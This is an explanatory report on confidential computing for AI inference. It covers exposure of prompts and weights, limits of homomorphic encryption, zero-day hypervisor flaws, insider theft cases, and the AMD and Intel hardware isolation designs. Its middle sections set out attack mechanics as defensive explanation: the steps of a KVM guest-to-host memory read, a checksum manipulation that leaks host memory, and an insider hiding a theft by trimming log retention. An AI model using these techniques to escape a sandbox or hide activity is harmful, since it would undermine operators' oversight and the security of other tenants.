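# Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Malicious Insiders: What Confidential Computing Protects AI Systems Against

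## What an AI service exposes while it runs

Confidential computing lets people run software on someone else's computer without the operator being able to read the data inside it. Processor makers build the isolation and encryption into their chips, and cloud companies rent out machines that use them. This matters for AI because an AI service holds both the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the prompts and documents that users send. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner, and the prompts may reveal a patient's history or a company's unpublished earnings.

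Security engineers distinguish between data at rest, which is stored on a disk; data in transit, which is crossing a network; and data in use, which is in memory or a processor while a program computes on it. Standard encryption protects data at rest and in transit well, but it does not protect data in use. While a model is answering questions, all its weights are data in use.

### The path of one request

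Suppose a doctor types a question about a patient into a chat assistant whose model runs in a cloud data centre. The doctor's device encrypts the text with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, so nobody tapping the line can read it. A front-end machine, the API server, must then decrypt the text to check the request and split the text into tokens, the word fragments a language model takes as input. The tokens then go to the inference server, which runs the model.

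The weights reach the inference server by another route. Their owner can encrypt them on disk, but when the service starts, a program decrypts them and loads them into the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. They stay there unencrypted, both during and between requests. The GPUs combine the tokens with the weights, layer by layer, and produce the answer one token at a time. The API server encrypts the answer and sends it to the doctor.

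*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), by Claude developer Anthropic, identifies the API server and the inference server as the two places where the company's service must handle a user's text unencrypted. Model weights must be unencrypted only on the inference server. Many services expose more than that minimum. *Model Side Confidential Inference* (Aziz and Shende, 2025) lists gateways, relays, logs, monitoring systems and the retrievers that fetch documents for the model as places that may hold prompts as plain text after the network encryption has ended. The inference server also holds more than prompts and weights for a thief to take. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, written for companies that deploy models on its GPUs, also lists responses, the intermediate results of each layer, data about each request and the KV cache, which stores partial results so the model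 doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens.

Stronger disk and network encryption would not prevent this exposure. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input numbers by weights and adds up the products. Multiplying numbers scrambled by ordinary encryption gives a useless result, so the GPU needs the unencrypted ones. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement of the computation. Disk encryption protects the weights from somebody who steals the disk, but somebody who controls the running server can wait for the program to decrypt them and then copy them out of memory.

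End-to-end encryption keeps a messaging company from reading its customers' messages because only the sender and the recipient need to read them. It can't keep an AI service from reading its users' requests, because the recipient is the server, which has to read the text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives this as the reason the company could not simply extend end-to-end encryption to its cloud AI features.

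### Why not compute on encrypted data?

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it. If Enc(x) is an encrypted number from the prompt and w is a model weight, the server can compute w · Enc(x), which the user decrypts to get approximately w · x. The server never has the key, so the user can rely on mathematics to keep the prompt secret without trusting the server's hardware or staff.

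Homomorphic encryption makes a model run far more slowly. CKKS, the scheme researchers mostly use for language models, supports only addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts the positions of numbers packed into one ciphertext. Engineers must approximate everything else in the model with polynomials. A ciphertext can also go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it, a slow step known as bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 of these refreshes to process one 128-token prompt with Llama3-8B, a model of eight billion weights. On a single H100, a data-centre GPU, it took 370 seconds to produce the first token. The same GPU took 0.03 seconds without encryption, so the encrypted run was about 12,000 times slower. The weights would have filled 112 terabytes once encoded for this kind of arithmetic,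 but compression reduced them to 982 gigabytes.

These figures are improving fast. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported 366.4 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same setup in *TurboFHE*, or 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. The single-GPU time is still about 3,000 times the unencrypted one, and it covers only reading the prompt. Jayashankar and colleagues leave efficient generation of the following tokens to future work. The largest models in use are also tens to hundreds of times bigger than the test model, with hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Jayashankar and colleagues see a use for the method now in work that can wait,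 such as screening genetic data or searching a law firm's files, but call it unsuitable for most interactive services.

A faster version would still leave the model's weights exposed, because the server in these systems holds them unencrypted. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. An intruder on the server could not read the doctor's question but could still steal the model. Homomorphic encryption also does not, by itself, prove that the server ran the right computation.

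Secure multi-party computation lets several computers work on a problem together without any of them learning all the inputs. It can hide the weights from the user as well as the prompt from the server. The computers must exchange large amounts of data throughout the calculation, and some protocols assume that they do not collude. BOLT, a system that combines this approach with homomorphic encryption, took 91 seconds to process a 128-token input with BERT-Base, an older and far smaller model than Llama, even over a local network.

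### Three parties and their secrets

For now, someone's server has to hold the data unencrypted, so it matters who can reach it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to keep the model's weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner, such as the doctor or the hospital, wants to keep the prompts and answers from the other two. The service provider supplies the machines. It has no secrets of its own to protect here, but it wants to be able to assure its customers that it cannot read theirs.

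One organisation can have more than one role. A company that runs its own model in its own data centre is both model owner and service provider, so its users have only one firm to worry about. Different firms hold these roles when a model owner rents capacity from a cloud company, as Apple does for some of its AI features. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a collaboration with Google and NVIDIA under which Apple's workloads run on Google Cloud, the first time Apple has extended its privacy commitments for cloud AI to data centres it does not own. Apple therefore has reason to protect those workloads from the data centre operator. If a model owner instead installs its model on a customer's own servers, the customer is both data owner and operator, and the model owner needs to protect the weights from the customer.

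A service can protect the weights without protecting the prompts, and vice versa. For instance, a provider could seal the weights inside protected hardware but decrypt every prompt on an ordinary server in front of it. This would satisfy the model owner, but the provider could still read the doctor's prompts.

### The layers of a server

Whether the service provider can read a customer's data depends on how a server is put together. A cloud company rarely hands over a whole machine. It uses a hypervisor, software that runs several virtual machines on one server and keeps them apart, and rents out the virtual machines. From the top down, the layers look like this:

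| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it on a rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Loads the model and answers requests | The customer |
| Guest operating system | Runs the application inside one virtual machine | The customer |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Divide the machine among virtual machines | The cloud provider |
| Firmware | Starts the machine before any operating system loads | The cloud provider, using vendors' code |
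| Hardware | Processors, GPUs, memory and the wiring between them | The cloud provider, which has physical possession |

The software inside the virtual machine is the guest. The firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor together make up the host.

Each layer of the system can ordinarily read the ones above it. The guest operating system allocates memory to the application and can read it. The hypervisor does the same for the whole guest, and can copy a running virtual machine's memory without the guest's software detecting it. Firmware starts before the hypervisor, so anyone who alters the firmware can start an altered hypervisor. Below these layers, data travels over physical wires to memory chips. The GPU has its own memory, which also needs guarding because debugging features can dump its contents.

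A guest ordinarily cannot read its hypervisor's memory, but the host's operator can read the guest's memory even if the customer patches the guest, encrypts its disks and chooses strong passwords. *Security Model*, which the AI company Cohere published for one of its hosted products, states that without confidential computing the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software firms, states that "security is only as strong as the layers below it." The consortium therefore argues for putting the protection in hardware, which has the fewest layers beneath it.

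### The threats and the terms

An attacker can gain control of the host in two ways that ordinary security handles badly. The first is to exploit a zero-day, a software or hardware flaw for which no fix exists when attackers first know of it. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track attacks for Google, counted 90 zero-days that were exploited in 2025 before a patch was public. The second is to act as a privileged insider, a person whose job gives legitimate high-level access. The standard example is a cloud administrator, but NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also includes support staff and the people who run storage, networks and the data centre itself. An outsider who uses a zero-day to take over a hypervisor has much the same power over a guest as an administrator who turns against a customer, and in both cases the guest is running on a malicious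 host.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the data to stay safe. For an ordinary virtual machine, that means all the layers in the table. Confidential computing aims to shrink this base, mainly by removing the host from it.

Confidential computing relies on two mechanisms. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area that the processor isolates and encrypts so that the host cannot read or alter its contents. Remote attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, that identifies which code is running in which TEE, so that a remote party such as a hospital or a model owner can check before sending anything secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes both in its definition of confidential computing as "the protection of data in use" through computation in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". This definition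 excludes homomorphic encryption, which also protects data in use.

How much the protection is worth depends on the attacker. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French state's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four:

- Another tenant, meaning a customer whose virtual machine or program shares the same server. Tenants should reach only their own resources, but a flaw in the isolation may let them learn about their neighbours, and a tenant who breaks out of the virtual machine may gain an administrator's powers.
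- A malicious administrator of the host, such as a rogue employee or partner, who can start and change workloads and, on an ordinary server, read and write their memory while they run.
- Somebody with physical access to the server, who can read and alter the contents of memory chips and the traffic between components, and who with enough skill may extract secrets from the TEE itself.
- The manufacturer or somebody in its supply chain, who could obtain the private keys inside the chips on which every attestation report depends. ANSSI puts in this group anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier.

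ANSSI expects ordinary virtual machines to give adequate protection against other tenants and recommends confidential computing as an extra layer. Confidential computing exists to stop malicious administrators. ANSSI knows of no other hardware-based protection against them on the market, but doubts that confidential computing withstands a determined administrator. Hardware vendors do not promise to stop physical attackers or compromised manufacturers.

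## Why unpatched flaws and privileged insiders get past ordinary controls

Companies defend their servers mainly by installing security updates, scanning for known weaknesses, watching for intruders and limiting what each employee may do. These measures stop many attacks but are much less effective against a zero-day, because defenders cannot fix or search for a flaw they do not know about. They are also less effective against a malicious administrator, because administrators run these measures.

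### Why defenders need to know about a flaw first

Most software flaws start as a programmer's mistake, which can sit in a product for years before anybody finds it. If the finder reports it, the developers write and publish a patch, which protects a server only after its operator installs it.

A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a machine with a public catalogue of known flaws, each with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. An unreported flaw has no number, so the scanner gives a clean result for a server that an attacker could take over.

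Signature-based intrusion detection tools look for traces of attacks that analysts have already studied, so they may miss a new one. Other tools flag unusual behaviour, such as a web server copying a customer database at night, and can detect intruders even if the flaw they used was unknown. These tools help only where a sensor can record the behaviour. Charrier and colleagues point out that most routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a company's network lack such tools. They counted 14 exploited zero-days in those devices in 2025 and think the true number is higher.

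For weeks before a patch existed, attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations. Charrier and colleagues date the first exploitation to 9 August 2025 at the latest, with suspicious activity from 10 July. In late September, executives at numerous companies began to receive emails from extortionists who said they had stolen the companies' data.

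Flaws can stay hidden far longer than that. Pebblebed's *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* analyses 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most cloud servers. The average bug lasted 2.1 years before discovery and the longest 20.7 years. The sample includes many bugs that no attacker could use. It also leaves out undiscovered bugs, so the real average is probably longer.

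### Four years inside the Linux hypervisor

In 2026, researchers at Terra Security used their own virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean to read about 127 GB of the host server's memory. They exploited a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes the test based on the two companies' disclosures.

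KVM confines each virtual machine with a nested page table, which translates the memory addresses the guest uses into real locations on the server. The processor finds this table through a pointer, a stored address. Some hosts also let a guest run a virtual machine of its own inside the first, which engineers call nested virtualization. The attack used this feature in four steps:

1. The guest starts a nested virtual machine and then stops it with a reset signal called INIT.
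2. KVM should now restore the pointer to the outer guest's own table. It skips this, so the pointer leads to a page of memory that the kernel has already freed.
3. The kernel reuses the freed page, and the guest fills it with entries of its own choosing.
4. The processor follows the forged entries as if they were the real table. They can name any physical page on the server.

On DigitalOcean's server, the researchers only read memory. They tested writing on their own machine, which hosted no customers, and changed 32 bytes of the running host kernel. An attacker who can write to the host kernel can take over the host and every ordinary guest on it. On a server used for AI, the memory an attacker could reach could hold users' prompts, the keys that decrypt the model's files, and weights on their way to the GPUs. If the neighbouring guests had been confidential virtual machines, whose memory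 the processor encrypts, the same read should have returned scrambled data from their memory.

A 2022 security fix created the flaw. Developers repaired a different nested-virtualization bug, CVE-2022-3344, by changing the code that handles resets, but they missed the page-table pointer. Wu, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, estimates that about 6% of Linux kernel patches are incorrect, and some of these add new security flaws or leave the old one partly open. One frequent cause of incomplete fixes is that a developer repairs one piece of code and overlooks similar code elsewhere, according to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025).

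| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | The incomplete fix for CVE-2022-3344 brings the flaw into Linux |
| 21 October 2026 | KVM's maintainers learn of the flaw |
| 2 November 2026 | The maintainers merge a fix |
| 17 November 2026 | Linux developers release corrected kernels |
| 18 November 2026 | Terra Security publishes its analysis |
| 25 November 2026 | Debian 12 and four Ubuntu versions still have no fix |

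The flaw was in the kernel for almost four years before any defender reported it, and the repair came weeks after the report. Prompt patching shortens only the time between report and repair. Before the report, a company that installed every update on the day it came out was still vulnerable, and it got the flaw earlier than a company that updated slowly.

Nobody knows for certain whether an attacker used the flaw during those four years. VirtFusion, which sells virtualization software, knew of no use outside research, and nobody had published attack code. But there is no guidance for detecting past attempts, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacker used it.

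The flaw affected only servers with AMD processors and nested virtualization switched on, and many of the cloud providers that the researchers surveyed had not switched it on. The attacker also needed full control of a guest on a vulnerable host. That control is hard to gain over the internet, but anyone who rents a virtual machine on a public cloud has it.

### The weeks between report and repair

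The corrected kernels came out 27 days after the maintainers were notified, which is quick for a large software project. Servers remained exposed for longer, partly because most companies get Linux through distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, each of which tests and repackages the kernel. On 25 November, TecAdmin, a site for Linux administrators, found that Debian 13 had the fix but Debian 12 and Ubuntu 22.04 through 26.10 did not. Ubuntu's special kernels for the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds also lacked it. DigitalOcean avoided waiting for a distribution by fixing its own hosts with a live patch, which changes a kernel while it is running.

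Linux development is public, so anyone could study the fix from the moment the maintainers merged it, 15 days before the corrected kernels came out. Defenders used to rely on the weeks or months of skilled work it took to turn a fix into an attack, but LinuxSecurity's *How AI Is Shrinking Linux's Security Patch Window* argues that they no longer can.

Operators also have to decide how urgent a fix is, and experts may disagree. The Linux kernel's own security team scored CVE-2026-99312 at 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6 because it judged that an attacker could only crash the server. Five days after The Hacker News reported that score, TecAdmin listed Red Hat's score as 7.8. A company that patches in order of severity could reasonably have delayed the fix based on the 5.6.

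A large cloud can take days to patch even a flaw it treats as urgent. Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), another memory error in KVM, had been in the code since 2010 and became public on 6 July 2026. The French cloud company OVHcloud received the alert the next day and took a week to patch tens of thousands of hosts running about a million virtual machines. Levrard (2026), in *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*, explains why the company rejected quicker options. Waiting for official packages would have made it depend on somebody else's schedule. Switching off nested virtualization would have interfered with moving running guests between servers and might have broken services for customers who used the feature. A live patch would have required a kernel setting that permits changes to running code, which weakens the kernel's hardening and the company's ability to detect a compromise.

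### How often attackers find the flaw first

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. The counts cover only attacks that were detected and disclosed, and every flaw in the 2025 figure has since received a patch. A zero-day that attackers are still using unnoticed is not counted, so 90 is a minimum.

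Software and equipment for businesses accounted for 43 of the year's 90 zero-days, the highest number and share so far. Hypervisors are among the targets, and Charrier and colleagues report that attackers continue to exploit products from VMware, a large maker of virtualization software. Roughly 35% of the 90 were memory-corruption errors, the broad class that includes the KVM flaw.

The count gives a company some idea of how likely a zero-day attack on its cloud provider's host is. Ninety is small compared with the tens of thousands of flaws added to the CVE catalogue each year, and most intrusions do not need a zero-day. But the attackers who have them are often well funded. Charrier and colleagues attribute more of the 2025 cases to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments and other clients, than to traditional state espionage groups. They also link at least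 ten to Chinese espionage groups. Valuable model weights could plausibly attract such attackers.

### Faster discovery with AI

Finding a flaw in a hypervisor used to take a specialist months. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, published an escape from a KVM guest to its host, partly to show that such attacks were more than theoretical. The bug had been exploitable for only about five months when Wilhelm found it, so few real systems had it. Older flaws are now being found more quickly.

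In October 2026 Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in how the Linux host handles network packets from its guests. A guest could send a 28-byte packet with misleading instructions for calculating its checksum, the number that computers use to detect damage in transit. The host then wrote the checksum over the header's length field, changing the length from 20 bytes to 60. When the host copied the 60-byte "header", it included 32 bytes of its own neighbouring memory. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes how Yibelo's team later used the bug to take full control of a host in its laboratory. The demonstration ran without a protective layer that production systems are supposed to use, and Amazon said its main cloud services were not affected. Vercel, a web-hosting company that had offered a $1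 million prize for such findings, confirmed a leak of host memory on its production systems.

The discovery took three days and under $700 of computing with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. That figure excludes the time the researchers spent directing the search and checking the results. Anthropic's Claude needed still less direction in *MAD Bugs*, where researchers at the security company Calif asked it to find a way out of a virtual machine in QEMU, the program that imitates disks, screens and other devices for many such machines. After a handful of prompts, Claude had found a chain of flaws and written about 1,500 lines of working attack code.

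In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular server administration tool. Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the code's invented severity score and textbook formatting. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but mistakes in their code probably interfered, and the tool's maker has since fixed the flaw.

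AI helps defenders too. Researchers found PwnEscape before anyone had publicly established malicious use, and Linux developers accepted a fix on 8 October. Each old flaw that defenders repair is one fewer for attackers, so easy ones may eventually become scarce. Until then, operators have more emergencies to handle. Januscape, PwnEscape and CVE-2026-99312 all became public between July and November 2026. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said he expected more 10- or 15-year-old flaws to surface over the following 12 to 18 months. The annual counts cannot yet show how much AI has changed attacks, because the latest complete year is 2025.

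### Why administrators are hard to detect

A malicious administrator does not need a zero-day, because the job comes with a valid login. An engineer diagnosing a crashed virtual machine may have to copy its memory, and one who wants to steal a customer's prompts could copy the same memory with the same command. Monitoring would record an authorised action in both cases, and telling them apart would require knowing the engineer's purpose.

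Insiders also know something about how their employer monitors them. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied the company's confidential documents into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The indictment, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*, says this helped him avoid immediate detection. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he also had an intern use his identification card while he was in China so that he would seem to be at his office.

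An administrator may be able to change the logs that would reveal a theft. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a wireless equipment maker, had administrative access to his employer's accounts at Amazon's cloud service. In December 2020 he used it to download gigabytes of confidential data, and he shortened the retention period of some logs to one day to hide the theft. He then joined the team responding to the incident while posing as an anonymous hacker and demanding about $1.9 million. He pleaded guilty, and in May 2023 a federal court in New York sentenced him to six years in prison. Investigators identified him partly because a brief failure of his home internet connection exposed his IP address in a log he had not erased.

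### Least privilege, two-person approval and logging

Least privilege, which means giving each employee only the access the job requires, works well for most staff. Someone who replaces failed disks does not need to log in to a hypervisor, and a support agent who can restart a customer's virtual machine has no reason to read its memory. But somebody must be able to repair the hypervisor, and on an ordinary server that access includes the guests' memory. For example, whoever can install the fixes described above, by putting a new kernel on tens of thousands of hosts, can also install a kernel that copies out the guests' data. If a company automates the work so that no engineer logs in by hand, the people who control the automation have that power instead. Administrators who manage permissions may also be able to extend their own.

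Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. This is a stronger control because a dishonest administrator now needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. But the second person has to understand what they are approving. The 2022 change that created CVE-2026-99312 passed the kernel maintainers' normal review, even though its flaw was an honest mistake. A flaw that a skilled engineer had deliberately disguised would be harder to catch. Companies also tend to keep an emergency route that skips approval so that engineers can restore a failed service at any hour, and an insider can invent an emergency to use it. Two-person approval does not stop someone who breaks in through a hypervisor flaw, because they never go through the approval system.

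Logging records who did what, which may deter an insider and lets investigators reconstruct events. It doesn't stop the first theft, and stolen weights are just as useful to the thief after the company discovers the loss. An administrator of the host can often switch off or alter its logs. The usual defense is to send the logs immediately to a separate system that other people control, which protects the entries already sent. But an administrator who has altered the host's software can still keep the theft out of the logs it sends. The customer's own logs don't help, because the guest cannot detect the theft.

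Together, the three controls make insider theft harder and riskier, and a company without hardware isolation would be foolish not to use them. Another weakness is that a cloud provider designs and runs the controls itself, so its customers have to take its word, or an auditor's, that they were working on a particular day.

### What insiders at AI companies have taken

Ding's case is the best documented at an AI company. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the stolen material covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom networking card. The list does not include model weights. Ding was an engineer on that infrastructure with legitimate access to confidential information about it, and memory encryption on Google's servers would not have stopped him from copying documents on a laptop.

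A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but the trade-secret convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

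Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 over a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. Staff had found it on 30 September behind a television, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. According to the FBI, the company found the device within days of its installation and then added a camera to the room, which caught him checking it. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that he is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications. He has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Ordinary security can work quickly against an insider who leaves something physical behind.

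Two former Google engineers and the husband of one of them are charged with stealing secrets about the Tensor processor in Google's phones. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that the indictment, which a US court unsealed in February 2026, contains 14 felony counts.

| Case | What the person took or allegedly sought | Model weights | Legal position |
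|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | None among the listed material | Convicted of trade-secret theft, espionage counts overturned, appealing |
| Engineer at OpenAI | Conversations in a conference room | OpenAI saw no sign of access | Charged, pleaded not guilty |
| Two former Google engineers and one's husband | Phone-processor secrets | None alleged | Indicted in February 2026 |
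| Nickolas Sharp, wireless-equipment maker | His employer's confidential data | None | Pleaded guilty, six years in prison |

None of these cases involved stolen weights or a cloud provider's administrator reading a customer's memory. Sharp's case comes closest to the latter, but he misused his own employer's cloud accounts and had no control over Amazon's hosts. The cases are good evidence that trusted staff steal valuable technology and that monitoring can miss them for months, but much weaker evidence of how often cloud administrators spy on the machines they run. Court records cover only people who were caught, and a customer would have nothing to report if an administrator copied a guest's memory from the host.

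## The case for hardware isolation: taking the host out of the trusted set

Companies handle hypervisor flaws and dishonest administrators as separate problems because patching addresses only the first and vetting staff only the second. Supporters of confidential computing, mainly chip makers, cloud companies and some AI developers, point out that an attacker who succeeds by either route can run any software on the host, which on an ordinary server gives access to every guest's memory. If the processor keeps the host out of that memory, the same barrier stops both attackers.

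### One adversary instead of two

MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft from an American non-profit research organisation, uses a single entry, the "system operator", for both a malicious insider at the cloud provider and an outsider who has gained privileged access to the provider's infrastructure. This attacker controls the hypervisor, the host operating system, the network and the disks, and can start and stop virtual machines or tamper with the data passing between a guest and its devices. MITRE assumes that the attacker cannot get inside the processor chip, break AES-256 encryption or forge the chip's signatures. For AI services, Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, whether through a cyber attack or an insider.

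The Confidential Computing Consortium calls this merged attacker the "owner/operator/pwner" of a platform, where "pwner" is hacker slang for someone who has taken over a machine. The consortium's stated goal is to make an attack from that position too costly to be worthwhile, though it admits that nation states may judge the cost differently.

AMD came to this view in stages. Its first memory encryption for virtual machines, introduced in 2016 as SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization), assumed a hypervisor that AMD (2020) calls "benign but vulnerable", meaning that the provider meant no harm but its software might have exploitable bugs. The newer SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) treats the hypervisor, the host's firmware, the device drivers and all other virtual machines as malicious and possibly working together.

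Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that developers usually leave the host out of the trusted base because it contains so much software to attack, and that this does not imply malice. A customer who is certain that the provider is honest therefore still has a reason to use a confidential virtual machine.

With hardware isolation, the processor applies the same rules to all host software, regardless of who started it or why, so protection does not depend on defenders finding a flaw before attackers do or working out an administrator's intent.

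Removing the hypervisor from the trusted base makes the customer depend more on the processor, its firmware and its maker, and a zero-day in that firmware could expose every guest that relies on it. Supporters accept this trade-off because the remaining trusted base is smaller, a cloud administrator cannot simply replace firmware signed by the chip maker, and customers can check remotely which version is running.

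The provider also has reason to distrust its customers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that a tenant's program may attack the host. Confidential virtual machines do not make this problem worse, because the hypervisor still confines each guest. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that the hypervisor can always regain control of the processor or shut a guest down.

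Pattern Labs and Anthropic also cite *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for models so dangerous that their owners must plan for theft by state-sponsored hackers. Its conditions are that the TEE includes protections against physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights is created and kept inside the TEE, and the code there is fixed in advance, audited and signed. Renting a confidential virtual machine and copying the weights into it is therefore not enough to follow the recommendation.

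### A memory key for each virtual machine

When a confidential virtual machine starts on an AMD server, the hardware generates a random encryption key for that virtual machine alone. The key stays in dedicated registers inside the processor, and no software, including the hypervisor, can read it.

Suppose the guest is the inference server working on the doctor's question. When its program reads part of the question, the processor fetches encrypted bytes from the memory chips and decrypts them with the guest's key. It computes on the unencrypted values inside the processor and encrypts the results before writing them back to memory. The program needs no changes because the hardware handles the encryption and decryption.

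In symbols, if P is a block of data, a is its address and K is the guest's key, the memory chips hold

C = E(K, a, P)

where E is the encryption function. The address is part of the calculation so that the same data stored in two places gives different ciphertext. Otherwise somebody reading the memory could see which blocks were identical and learn something from the repetition.

Host software can request the contents of any memory address, but the hardware does not decrypt the guest's data for it. An engineer who copies the guest's memory gets ciphertext, whether the purpose is to diagnose a crash or to steal the weights. The command and the log entry are the same as on an ordinary server, but the copy is useless without the key.

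Data also sits in the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. The hypervisor regularly interrupts a guest and takes over the processor, and under the original SEV it could then read the guest's register contents. In 2017 AMD added a feature that encrypts the registers at each handover, and SEV-SNP includes it.

A guest must exchange data with the network and the disks, so it cannot encrypt everything with a key that nobody else has. It marks each 4-kilobyte page of its memory as private or shared. The host can read shared pages, so the guest has to encrypt what it puts there in software, using HTTPS for network traffic, for example, and full-disk encryption for files. The network encryption protecting the doctor's question therefore has to end inside the protected guest, not on an ordinary front-end server.

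### Keeping track of who owns each page

Encryption stops the host from reading a page but not from changing it. Suppose the guest keeps a list of customers whose access it has revoked. A malicious host could save the encrypted page holding that list before a revocation and put the old copy back afterwards. The old copy would decrypt correctly, and the guest would let the customer in again. This is called a replay attack, and the host doesn't need the key to carry it out.

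AMD's remedy is to guarantee that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The processor enforces this mainly with the Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for each 4-kilobyte page that guests may use. Each entry records the page's owner. The owner can be the hypervisor, a particular guest or the secure processor, which is a separate component on AMD's chip that manages protected guests. If a guest owns the page, the entry also records the guest address where the page should appear, so the processor can check the address translations in the hypervisor's page tables.

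When host software tries to write to a guest's private page, the processor finds the physical page, looks up its entry and denies the write because the host does not own the page. Host reads skip this check because they return only ciphertext. The processor checks every read and write the guest makes to its private pages.

The host also cannot make itself the owner by writing to the table like ordinary memory. It has to use a special processor instruction, which lets it give a page to a guest or take one back. A newly assigned page is unusable until the guest accepts it with another instruction, which only the guest can run on its own memory.

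The acceptance step defeats an attack in which the host leaves the guest's page alone but changes its own page tables so that the guest's address leads to a different physical page. The host must first assign the new page to the guest, and the hardware marks that page as not yet accepted. The guest gets an exception when it touches the page. Since the guest has a record of accepting that address before, the exception indicates that the hypervisor is misbehaving, and the guest can shut itself down. This works only if the guest's operating system never accepts the same address twice, so part of the protection depends on correct software inside the guest.

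AMD says it designed the technology to do all of this but does not guarantee that its products achieve it. Researchers have since found ways around parts of the design, as a later section describes.

### Intel's design and the enclaves before it

Commercial confidential computing began with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which use an area called an enclave to protect selected code and data within one program rather than a whole virtual machine. Developers split the program into a trusted part inside the enclave and an untrusted part that deals with the operating system. ANSSI notes that a small enclave is easier to review, but that SGX slows down programs that need a lot of memory or input and output, and lacks support for GPUs. Developers also found splitting programs so awkward that they built frameworks to put whole applications into enclaves, which made the enclaves larger and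 harder to review.

A large language model needs GPUs and a great deal of memory, so a confidential virtual machine suits it better. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) both protect the whole guest and run existing applications without source code changes. However, the trusted base is larger because it includes the guest's entire operating system.

TDX adds a layer of software where AMD relies on its table and the secure processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes a module that manages the separation between host and guest. Intel supplies and digitally signs the module, which runs in a new processor mode. The host still schedules guests and assigns resources, but the module stands between it and the guest's protected state.

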